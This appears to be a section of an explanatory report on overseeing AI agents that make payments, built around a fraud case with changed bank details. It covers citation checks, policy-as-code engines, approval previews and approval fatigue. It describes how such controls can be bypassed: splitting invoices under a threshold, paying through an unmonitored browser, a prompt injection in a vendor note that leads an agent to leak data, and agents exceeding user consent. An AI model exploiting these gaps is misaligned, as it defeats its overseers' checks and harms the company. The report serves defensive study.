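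In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers report a larger measurement. They gave 14 models 130 research queries, extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page would miss most of these failures.

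As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the links still worked and the sources stayed on topic. An agent that reads four documents before paying an invoice is closer to the low end of that range, where more claims were supported. However, the study excluded systems that cite a company's internal documents, so its results may not apply to such an agent.

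The absolute figures may be too harsh. A language model acted as the judge, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation meant only for the last sentence could be counted as a failure several times. Results vary a great deal with such choices. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which systems scored between 78% and 94% for citation accuracy, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

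Part of the disagreement is over how to count partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations from three models to real biomedical papers and trial records. A model judged that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it at all, while a second judge put the last figure at 10.6%. By the first judge's figures, the error rate is 16% if partial support counts as correct and 63% if it counts as an error. The stricter count is the right one for a payment rule, because a receipt for most of the goods does not show that all of them arrived.

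A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found support for many such claims in a different source cited elsewhere in the same answer, and for some in pages that the agent had retrieved but never cited. An auditor with the full list of retrieved documents can often repair such a link. None of these studies concerns payments, so a company that wants an error rate for its own agent has to sample and check that agent's links.

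### LEDGER's graph of claims and evidence

A long run may contain hundreds of steps, and a table of claims does not show how the agent got from one to the next. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, turn the log of a run into a graph that a reviewer can follow backwards from a conclusion. The graph has three layers:

- Trace Records hold the messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary code copies from the session's transcript.
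- Evidence Nodes group those records into units of work, such as a command together with its output. Files, tables and plots have nodes of their own.
- Workflow Nodes group the units into phases, such as inspecting data, validating a result or stating a conclusion.

Labelled connections join the nodes. A step *uses* a file or *produces* one, a requirement *frames* later work, a finding *informs* a later step, a change is *checked_by* a test, and evidence *supports* a claim.

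The Trace Records in LEDGER are copies, so they deserve more trust than the groupings and connections, which a language model chooses. A *supports* connection is therefore a model's opinion and needs the same test as any other evidence link. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the graph as an aid to auditing and keeping the original records one click away.

They tried the system on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. Its first script crashed because a software package was missing. A reviewer could trace the reported daily pattern back through the plot and tables to the crash, the repair and the successful rerun. In the other, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The graph showed that the agent had written the function in two stages, which can't be seen in the final code. The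 first version passed its tests, and the agent then checked how the library handled missing nodes and added a safeguard and another test.

These examples show that a program can build such a graph from an unmodified agent session and that its paths can be informative. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the connections were correct, whether a second attempt would produce the same graph, or whether reviewers found more errors with it than with a plain log. Coding also suits the method because it leaves files and test results behind. For INV-2291, the graph would presumably connect the payment to the purchase order and the goods receipt, but a reviewer would have to notice that it contained no call-back.

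### Checking claims before the agent acts

All these checks could run after the money has gone. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, propose a method called SAVER that checks an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it or stores it in memory. The model first writes four versions of its reasoning under different instructions, for example to begin with assumptions or with evidence. SAVER selects two versions that differ in structure, so that they are less likely to share the same mistake. An auditing procedure, which relies on the same underlying model, then examines each step against the task, the earlier steps and the evidence available at that point. In the formal definition, each step has a support score between 0 and 1, and the main measure is:

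unsupported share = (steps with a score below 0.5) ÷ (all steps)

The auditor assigns each fault to one of six types: a missing assumption, an invalid precondition, an unjustified inference, circular reasoning, a contradiction or an overgeneralisation. It also states what would count as a fix. The model rewrites only the faulty steps, and the cycle repeats until the auditor finds no more faults, up to ten times. In one example, an agent asked for an arena's seating capacity guessed 3,700 from a plausible range. The auditor flagged the guess, and the repaired version used the exact figure from a retrieved sentence.

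Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on six sets of questions with three small models. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Method | Unsupported steps | Reasoning with no detected fault | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46.4% | 7.4% | 34.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 27.4% | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several agents | 23.9% | 36.7% | 43.1% |
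| SAVER | 9.1% | 81.4% | 43.7% |
| SAVER without repair | 37.6% | 33.7% | 44.0% |

The fall in unsupported steps is large, but the same auditing procedure that guided SAVER's repairs also scored the results, which favours SAVER over the other methods. Scores from independent human judges would be more convincing. The last two rows show that repair removed most of the unsupported steps but barely changed the number of correct answers, so the model often reached the same answer whether or not its written steps had support. Yuan and colleagues call the repaired reasoning "faithful", meaning that the evidence supports it. They did not test whether it caused the answer.

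The experiments covered only question answering, with no payments or other actions that are hard to undo. On INV-2291, the method would pass both of the agent's claims because both have support. It could still have stopped the payment if the auditor had noticed the missing assumption that the new account belongs to the supplier. A model is much more likely to notice this if the evidence it is given includes PAY-4 and the date the bank details changed.

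## Linking a decision to policies and rules

Sources supported both of the agent's claims about INV-2291, but the call-back that PAY-4 requires was missing. A company can catch a missing call-back before the money moves by turning PAY-4 into a program that checks each payment the agent tries to make, an approach engineers call policy as code.

### From a written policy to a check

The checking program sits between the harness and the payment system. When the model produces a payment call, the program does the following:

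1. It finds the rules that cover this tool and selects the version in force at that moment. If version 2 of PAY-4 had required no call-back, using it by mistake would reverse the verdict.
2. It collects the facts that the rule's conditions mention, such as the date on which the supplier's bank details changed. Each fact needs a named field and a system that holds it.
3. It evaluates the conditions in ordinary code, without asking the model.
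4. It allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Version 3 of PAY-4 might then look like this:

```
PAY-4, version 3
applies to every payment call with amount > EUR 25,000

look up, by invoice number:
    order      the purchase order that the invoice matches
    receipt    the goods receipt for that order
    changed    the date the supplier's bank details last changed
    callback   an employee's record of a call to the supplier,
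               dated on or after "changed"

if any lookup fails                          -> REFER
if order or receipt does not exist           -> BLOCK
if changed is within the last 30 days
   and callback does not exist               -> BLOCK
otherwise                                    -> ALLOW
```

Whoever writes a policy as code has to settle questions that the text leaves open. The code here, for example, doesn't count a call made before the bank details changed. PAY-4 also doesn't specify which telephone number the employee should use. If the employee calls a number given in the email of 9 May, a fraudster may answer, and the code would accept the call. A better version would require the number that the company had on file before the change.

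The source of each field matters as much as the condition. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount rule in an online shop. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the tool call, which the model writes. For a payment, the amount in the tool call is the right figure to test even though the model wrote it, because that sum will leave the account. But a field such as "call-back done: yes" would not prove that the call-back happened, because the model wrote it, so the program has to search the call-back register itself.

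### Checking INV-2291

On 12 May the agent calls the payment tool with an amount of €48,200, so PAY-4 applies. The program finds purchase order PO-8814 and goods receipt GR-5520. The supplier record shows a change of bank details three days earlier, and the call-back register has no entry since then, so the program blocks the payment. The program does not read the agent's sentence about the matching order. Once an employee has phoned the supplier and logged the call, the agent can submit the payment again.

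The program should store its verdict with the rule, the version and the values it used, for example "PAY-4 v3, BLOCK, bank details changed 9 May, no call-back found". This line links the action to the rule, much as an evidence link connects a claim to a passage. If the program blocks a payment, an auditor also knows why, because ordinary code produced the block. If it allows a payment, the line shows that PAY-4 permitted it, but not why the agent chose to pay.

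The check enforces only the conditions written into it. PAY-4 does not compare the account number in the call with the one on file, so the code could allow a payment to an account number the model invented. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS article, describes a similar failure, in which an agent looks up one customer and then sends money to another customer's account. An agent could also split the €48,200 into two payments of €24,100, neither of which would trigger PAY-4. The company needs further rules to close both gaps.

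### Policies that exist only in the prompt

Pasting PAY-4 into the agent's instructions and asking the agent to name the rule it followed is much easier, but it gives an auditor little evidence. As with any other stated reason, the model can write "Paid under PAY-4, version 3" whether or not anything compared the payment with the rule.

AWS argues that a company should treat the model as untrusted for security purposes. A model does not reliably separate instructions from data, so it can follow text in an invoice instead of the company's policy.

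It is harder to say how often agents break rules given to them only as text. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has a shop's or an airline's policy in its prompt, talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change orders or bookings. The test compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of completing a retail task eight times in a row was under 25%. Newer models do much better. A failed task also does not always mean the agent broke a rule, since it may have followed the policy but changed the wrong order.

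Small error rates add up over many steps. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, calculates that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 loops without a mistake. The chance is closer to 37% if the errors are independent. Garman gave this example while launching a product that enforces rules, and the 0.1% rate is hypothetical.

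It also helps to put PAY-4 in the prompt, because an agent that has the rule can look for the call-back before it tries to pay, so the check has to block fewer calls. Refusals that name the rule help too. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS sandbox in which an agent may post to a chat channel three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait. For payments, however, an error that mentions the €25,000 threshold might lead an agent to split the invoice.

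### Rule languages and policy engines

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that constrain agents. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and an action to enforce. In one example, a money transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompts the user to inspect the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider leaves the decision with the model, so for PAY-4 it would add little beyond what an instruction in the prompt already does.

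In tests with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec's rules stopped every hazardous task. Without them, the robot had completed up to 79% of such tasks, depending on the type of hazard. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. With a coding agent, the rules flagged 333 programs, and reviewers then let 58 of them run because they were harmless. Checking the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while a whole task took 10 to 25 seconds. The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that rules can stop hazards somebody has already described, which is a fair match for PAY-4, but not how many hazards a rule's author would foresee.

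AWS sells a policy engine called AgentCore Policy. Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language, and apply to every tool call that passes through AWS's gateway. The engine denies a call unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids the call overrides any rule that permits it. The gateway hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always deny.

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, but, as InfoQ (2026) points out, the limits that companies want often concern a sequence of actions. AWS therefore added an extension, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares occurred within the previous hour.

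A similar rule for PAY-4 could require that the agent had already searched the call-back register and found an entry for this supplier. The rule could not check for the telephone call directly, because Dogwood has access only to events from the current session and at most 24 hours back, and an employee may have called two days earlier. The payment system is a better place for a limit on total payments to catch a split invoice. A Dogwood rule could also add up payments, but the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, and a new session resets the total to zero. If the company changes a Dogwood rule while a session is open, AWS ends the session, because the recorded history no longer matches the rules.

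A policy engine can check only the actions that reach it. If an agent could log in to the bank's website through a browser, a rule on the payment tool would not stop it from paying there. In Strands Box, the agent can read and write files that the user has given it access to without going through the policy engine. Marc Brooker of AWS, who wrote about the sandbox's design, told Help Net Security that the checking layer adds complex code, and a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy.

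### Tests of Aegis

Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers that intercepts tool calls before they run. It scans the call's text for signs of risk, applies the company's rules and returns "allow", "block" or "pending" (a person must decide). Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar system from a different vendor. Delay is therefore probably not a serious objection to checking every payment.

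The score of 48 out of 48 doesn't show what share of real attacks the program would stop, because the test cases were hand-picked. An attacker who knows the rules can also look for an attack that the rules don't cover. Even if the 48 cases had been a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their argument.

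The harmless calls in the test were routine operations such as database queries and file reads, and a finance department's calls may differ. At the same 1.2% false alarm rate, a department with 5,000 harmless calls a day would have 60 false alarms to review daily. The test also provides little evidence about ordinary mistakes. The agent could pay INV-2291 without having been attacked, and Aegis would reliably stop that payment only if someone had written PAY-4 into its rules.

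### When the code differs from the policy

A program that applies a mistranslated rule makes the same mistake every time. Companies now often use language models to translate rules. To examine how this goes wrong, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write AgentSpec rules for the coding agent, the household robot and a self-driving car. The rules caught 87% of the risky programs but prevented only five of eight traffic violations.

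Some of the rules followed the examples too closely. One meant to protect sensitive files covered only the files named in the examples. Another, based on a literal reading of a vague guideline about pouring liquids, banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but PAY-4 would allow the same kinds. A model that had seen only examples of emailed changes might write a rule that ignores bank details changed through a supplier website.

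In AgentCore Policy, a model turns a plain-English description into Cedar. Software then checks that the tools and fields in the rule exist, and converts the rule into a mathematical formula that it can analyse for all possible requests at once. AWS gives examples of errors that this analysis finds:

- A rule for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum can never apply. The author meant "or".
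- A rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items applies to every order.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, but another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers, so the permission has no effect.
- A bulk discount excludes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exclusion to cover only orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition looks stricter, but the shop now gives the discount on 73 limited-edition units, which the old rule refused.

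None of these checks compares the rule with what the company meant. If a translation turned "30 days" into "30 hours", the rule would pass them all, and the payment of INV-2291 would go through.

The proof can show that an agent's calls satisfy the formal rule, but not that the formal rule means the same as the English one. Garman's claim about AWS's newer service, Greenlight, is therefore too strong. He told the launch audience that its mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation", according to ITWeb. HKU SPACE's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* explains that another AWS product, which checks text against formal rules, even has a verdict for ambiguous translations.

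People still have to compare the rule with the policy, but some tools make this easier. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announces a feature that lets a reviewer check each generated rule against the original text. Greenlight shows which recorded tool calls a proposed change would block before anyone accepts it, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Running last year's payments through a new version of PAY-4 would quickly reveal a rule that blocks nearly everything or nothing. Greenlight can also draft rules from logs of past tool calls, which seems risky because if agents had often paid without a call-back, the draft might omit that step.

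### Conflicts, exceptions and missing facts

When one rule permits a payment and another forbids it, Cedar always applies the prohibition, which is a sensible default for payments. This default does not help when the company has two incompatible duties. Suppose a contract obliges the company to pay this supplier by 12 May, but nobody at the supplier answers the required call-back. The program can hold the payment, but someone with authority has to decide whether to pay late or waive the call-back.

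The program should accept a waiver only as a grant, which is a permission with a stated scope that a system other than the agent issues and records. A grant for INV-2291 might name the employee who issued it, the invoice and an expiry date. A statement in the prompt that the finance director has approved the payment is not a grant, because anyone who can add text to the prompt could have written it.

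The program also has to distinguish an unknown fact from a false one, which is why the pseudocode refers the payment to a person if the call-back register is offline. The wording of a rule can also affect what happens when a fact is missing. Suppose there is no call-back and the date of the last change to the bank details is missing. The rule "Block the payment if the bank details changed within 30 days and there is no call-back" may do nothing, and the payment goes through. The rule "Allow the payment only if the bank details are older than 30 days or there is a call-back" stops it. It is better to discover the gap before the payment is made, when someone can still find the date, because a missing field can leave an audit's verdict undecidable.

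An engine can also lack information about a whole tool. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that treats calls to any tool it has not catalogued as outside the scope of policy enforcement. (This is not the system of the same name that Nian and colleagues tested.) A company that installed a second payment tool and forgot to catalogue it might then have no check on those payments. AWS's engine would deny the calls until someone wrote a rule to permit them, which is less convenient but much safer.

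### Rules that need judgement

PAY-4 is mostly a structural rule, which a program can decide from recorded fields. "Disclose no identifying information" is a semantic rule, because applying it requires judging what a message means. For example, a message can identify a customer without giving a name by mentioning the only dentist in a small town. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural rules and list semantic ones as an open problem.

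Many rules combine structural checks with semantic judgements. PAY-4 requires a matching purchase order, and a program can compare quantities and prices but may not be able to determine whether the "assorted fixings" on an invoice are the bolts on the order. A condition that sounds structural can also require a semantic judgement. One of AgentSpec's example conditions, "contains sensitive info", looks like a yes-or-no field, but someone has to write the code that determines what is sensitive.

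One option is to replace the semantic rule with a structural one that covers most of the danger. In Strands Box, for instance, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder. The rule also blocks harmless requests and misses identifying information that the agent got elsewhere, but an auditor can determine exactly whether the agent complied.

The alternative is to have a second model assess the message. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a rule can depend on a score from an outside provider, such as a content-safety score. Comparing the score with a limit is a structural check, but a score produced by a model is still that model's estimate, so a record that reads "score 0.3, limit 0.5" can easily look more objective than it is.

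The judge's written rationale may be unreliable too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older type of program. They changed only the labels, showing the judges no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or an impressive but meaningless badge. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted substantially towards the labels. The researchers also measured whether the explanation changed when the verdict did not.

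The experiments concerned summaries, so they don't show how often a judge would misapply a disclosure rule. But a similar label could easily appear in a company, such as a note that the legal department has already approved the message. The company can test whether such a note affects the judge's decisions by giving it the same messages with and without the note.

Tapwal and colleagues also found that judges were much less sensitive to labels when they had to write down their evidence, with quotations, before scoring anything, and could not edit it afterwards. For the disclosure rule, the judge would list every passage that might identify someone before giving a verdict. An auditor could check that list against the message without relying on the judge's explanation. If the list is incomplete or the verdict doesn't follow from it, a person should review the message before the agent sends it.

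## Showing a decision to a person before it takes effect

A rule check refers some payments to a person, for example when a lookup fails or when somebody with authority must decide on a waiver. That person can judge the payment only from what appears on the screen. A decision preview shows the person what an action will do, on what evidence and under which rule, before the action takes effect.

### Plans, summaries and permission prompts

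A plan is one of several things agents already show people that resemble a preview. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft whose agent first writes a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps and must accept the plan before the agent starts. In one example, an employee who wants a shuttle to work corrects the booking link and the pick-up point in the plan, then approves the booking itself later. The later approval is necessary because a plan lacks the details of the action. An agent can write a plan to "check the invoices due today and pay them" before it has looked up any account numbers, so an employee who accepts that plan has not approved sending €48,200 to the account in the email of 9 May.

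An agent usually writes its own summary of what it has read or done, so the summary may omit whatever the agent overlooked. A permission prompt lets a person approve or refuse a particular command or tool call before it runs, but it often shows the command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

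### A preview of INV-2291

A preview of a payment should show the exact arguments of the call, including the account number. It should also show the state before and after the action, because "account ending 7731" means little to a reviewer who doesn't know that the supplier's account ended in 0462 until three days earlier. The preview should list any gaps in the evidence next to the evidence itself, and show each rule with its result. The reviewer also needs to know how hard the action is to undo and what happens if nobody approves it. If the preview doesn't show what happens without approval, paying looks like the only way to finish the task, although holding an invoice for a day may cost very little.

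The table below uses invented account numbers. It assumes that the company lets an employee decide instead of blocking the payment automatically.

| Part | What the reviewer sees on 12 May |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay €48,200 to the supplier on INV-2291, account ending 7731 |
| Before and after | Supplier's account: ending 0462 until 9 May, ending 7731 since. Invoice: "open" becomes "paid" |
| Evidence | The invoice matches PO-8814, revision 1. Goods receipt GR-5520 covers the order |
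| Gaps | No call-back on record since 9 May. Nothing on file shows who owns the new account |
| Rule | PAY-4, version 3: not met, call-back missing |
| Undoing it | The company can ask its bank to recall the money but may not get it back |
| Not acting | The invoice is due today and stays open. An employee can call the supplier on the old number and resubmit |

Software should fill in every line from the payment system, the supplier record and the rule check, without relying on the agent's stated reason. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues designed an approval screen on this principle in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). The screen takes the tool, file and recipient from a recorder that never relies on the agent's account of its own actions. It also repeats the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it, and lets the reviewer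 open the events behind each statement.

The same facts could also produce this preview:

> Pay invoice INV-2291 (€48,200)? Purchase order matched. Goods received. Supplier record updated 9 May. PAY-4: 2 of 3 documents attached.

Every statement in the approval request is true, but "supplier record updated" makes the most suspicious fact in the case, the changed account number, sound routine. "2 of 3" shows that something is missing but not what, and a busy reviewer may assume the missing document is a formality. A designer can prevent this by giving each condition of PAY-4 its own line, so that a missing call-back is as prominent as the purchase order. The old account number should appear beside the new one, and the button could read "Pay without call-back" instead of "Approve".

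The screen that Hossain and colleagues tested described an action's effect but did not label the action a violation. They left out the label partly so that the screen would contain exactly the same facts as the full event log they compared it with. A company has no such reason to hide the result of PAY-4, which ordinary code has already computed.

### Dry runs, diffs and simulations

Software has three common ways to preview an action's effects. A dry run executes an operation up to the point where it would change something, then reports what it would have done. For INV-2291, the payment system could validate the account number, check the company's balance and prepare the bank instruction without sending it. A diff shows only the differences between two versions of something, such as the change from 0462 to 7731. A simulation carries out the action on a copy or model of the system, for example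 to see how much cash the company would have left after paying all the invoices due that week.

Dry runs, diffs and simulations can show only effects within the systems they cover. A dry run on the company's side cannot show who will withdraw the money from the new account. A diff of the supplier record won't include an automatic email that the change triggers in another program. In a simulation, the supplier does whatever the programmer assumed it would do. The results also reflect the systems as they were when somebody ran the test, and the real systems may have changed by the time the agent acts.

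A useful preview of a command has to look up facts that the command doesn't contain but that can change its effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic checker that does this for the company's coding agent. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the checker looks at which changes exist. It also looks up whether the destination of an upload is public or private, because the same upload could be routine or a leak.

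Other effects depend on what the agent did several steps earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and a preview of this action alone would look harmless.

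To catch such cases, they built a monitor that tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it:

sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ …

The new file's list of sources includes every source of its inputs. The list may also include documents that the agent read but copied nothing from, but it does not omit any sensitive source. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares the list with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

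Of 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless actions. It caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but this fell to 60% when the researchers removed the links between files and to 64% when they withheld some of the records. Such a monitor would therefore probably miss more violations at a company whose agent can use tools that nobody logs.

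### Binding the approval to the action

An accurate preview offers no protection if a different payment then goes out. The approval has to apply to the displayed payment and to no other. One way to achieve this uses a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data. If anyone changes even one digit of the data, the fingerprint changes too. For INV-2291, the steps could be:

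1. The payment system puts the payee, account number, amount, currency and invoice number into a fixed order and computes their hash.
2. It builds the preview from those same values.
3. If the reviewer approves, an authorization server, which is separate from the agent, issues a grant that contains the hash, the reviewer's identity and an expiry time, perhaps 30 minutes later.
4. When the agent makes the payment call, the payment system computes the hash again from the values it is about to use. It refuses to pay if the hashes differ, the grant has expired or somebody has already used the grant.
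5. The payment system reads the supplier record again and reruns PAY-4. If the result has changed, it discards the approval and prepares a new preview.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a similar invented example with email. A firm requires an approved grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A user approves the grant at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the mail gateway delivers the message and computes a matching hash from the attachment. Because the hash depends on the file's contents, the agent could not have swapped in another document under the same name.

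The hash of an approved payment must cover the account number itself, which is easy to leave out. Suppose the payment call contains only a supplier number, and the payment system looks up the account just before paying. If someone changes the supplier's bank details after the approval, the call and its hash stay the same, but the money goes to a different account.

The final check is necessary even if the hash matches. Since the approval, another employee could have paid the same invoice, or the supplier could have reported that it never asked for a new account. An expiry time makes such changes less likely but does not rule them out. Ideally, the payment system would lock the relevant records while it checks them and pays, so that they can't change in between.

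Binding can show that the payment made was the one on the screen, but not that the reviewer read or understood the screen. How much a logged confirmation proves to an auditor depends partly on who wrote the log.

### How much one approval should cover

If a person approves each action separately, each approval can refer to one exact payment, but the person may face dozens of previews a day. Zhao argues that approving actions one at a time may encourage people to defer to the machine, and that a single approval for a batch can still be checked if its scope is clear. An employee could approve a list of 40 invoices with the account and amount for each, and a hash of the whole list would prevent the agent from adding a 41st. But INV-2291 might be the only suspicious payment among the 40, and the employee could miss it. The preview should put any supplier with new bank details at the top, or the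 company could exclude such payments from batches.

A batch approval is dangerous when nobody defines its limits. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had created a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

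A loose scope can also be misread. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing the company's checker on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The checker let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly treated an earlier request as consent. For instance, one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Similarly, "pay this supplier's invoices" shouldn't count as permission to pay an account that appeared three days ago.

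Under approval by risk tier, the type of action determines how much review it gets. Anthropic's coding agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project, because developers can review those edits later through version control. Most other actions go to the checker. A finance department might let small payments to long-standing accounts go through automatically, group larger ones into batches, and require a separate preview for any supplier with new bank details. This lets reviewers focus on the payments that need attention, but an action placed in the wrong tier may get no review.

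A review that finds a sample of approved actions sound is a better reason to move that kind of action to a lower tier than the fact that people always approve it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The practitioners also varied their oversight with the importance of the task, their trust in the tool and the time they had.

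### Whether better previews lead to better decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Valid requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
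| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, people approved about 8 percentage points fewer violations with the consequence stated than with the full log (95% interval from 20 points fewer to 4 points more). Stating the consequence didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 on each screen.

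The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. Their volunteers also saw violations in half of the requests, which probably made them more suspicious than an employee who sees one a month. Even so, people with the best screen approved almost a quarter of the violations.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people can change an agent's plan or its individual steps. The researchers gave 248 people six simulated tasks, including a credit card payment and a flight booking. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a plan that experts had given the top score or distrusted any other plan.

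By this measure, people were right about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plans. Three of the tasks had faulty plans, and 79% to 97% of the people who could not edit them trusted them anyway, depending on the task and group. These plans were clearly laid out and covered most of what the user had asked for, which may be why people trusted them.

Editing plans had mixed effects. It lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been perfect. In a currency task, however, the original plan put two transactions into a step that could hold only one, so nobody could complete the task without editing it. Among those who could edit it, between 10% and 13% succeeded.

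Approving or correcting individual actions helped most with a travel task, in which the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Without human involvement, 6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 23% when people could step in at each action. Stepping in made little difference to the credit card payment. These results give some support for reviewing actions as well as plans. They also cast doubt on Mozannar and colleagues' hope that users who have helped to write a plan can watch its execution less closely.

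The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A newer model would make fewer planning mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice. Being involved in both stages also took participants more mental effort and made them less confident. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent run the whole task in a simulation first, so people can look at the results and decide where to step in.

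A third study suggests that people rely heavily on visible signs of failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed defects when the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

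Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent about 11 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 6. More skilled programmers did better, but people who often used AI agents did not. The participants were reviewing finished code, so the numbers may not apply to payments. Still, ticks beside the purchase order and the goods receipt could reassure a reviewer as the passed checks did, which is a reason to show the missing call-back as a failure.

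### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying attention to approval requests because there are so many of them. Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. That rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them, so they don't approve everything. This isn't evidence that they are good at finding errors, because people can also reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

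To measure whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

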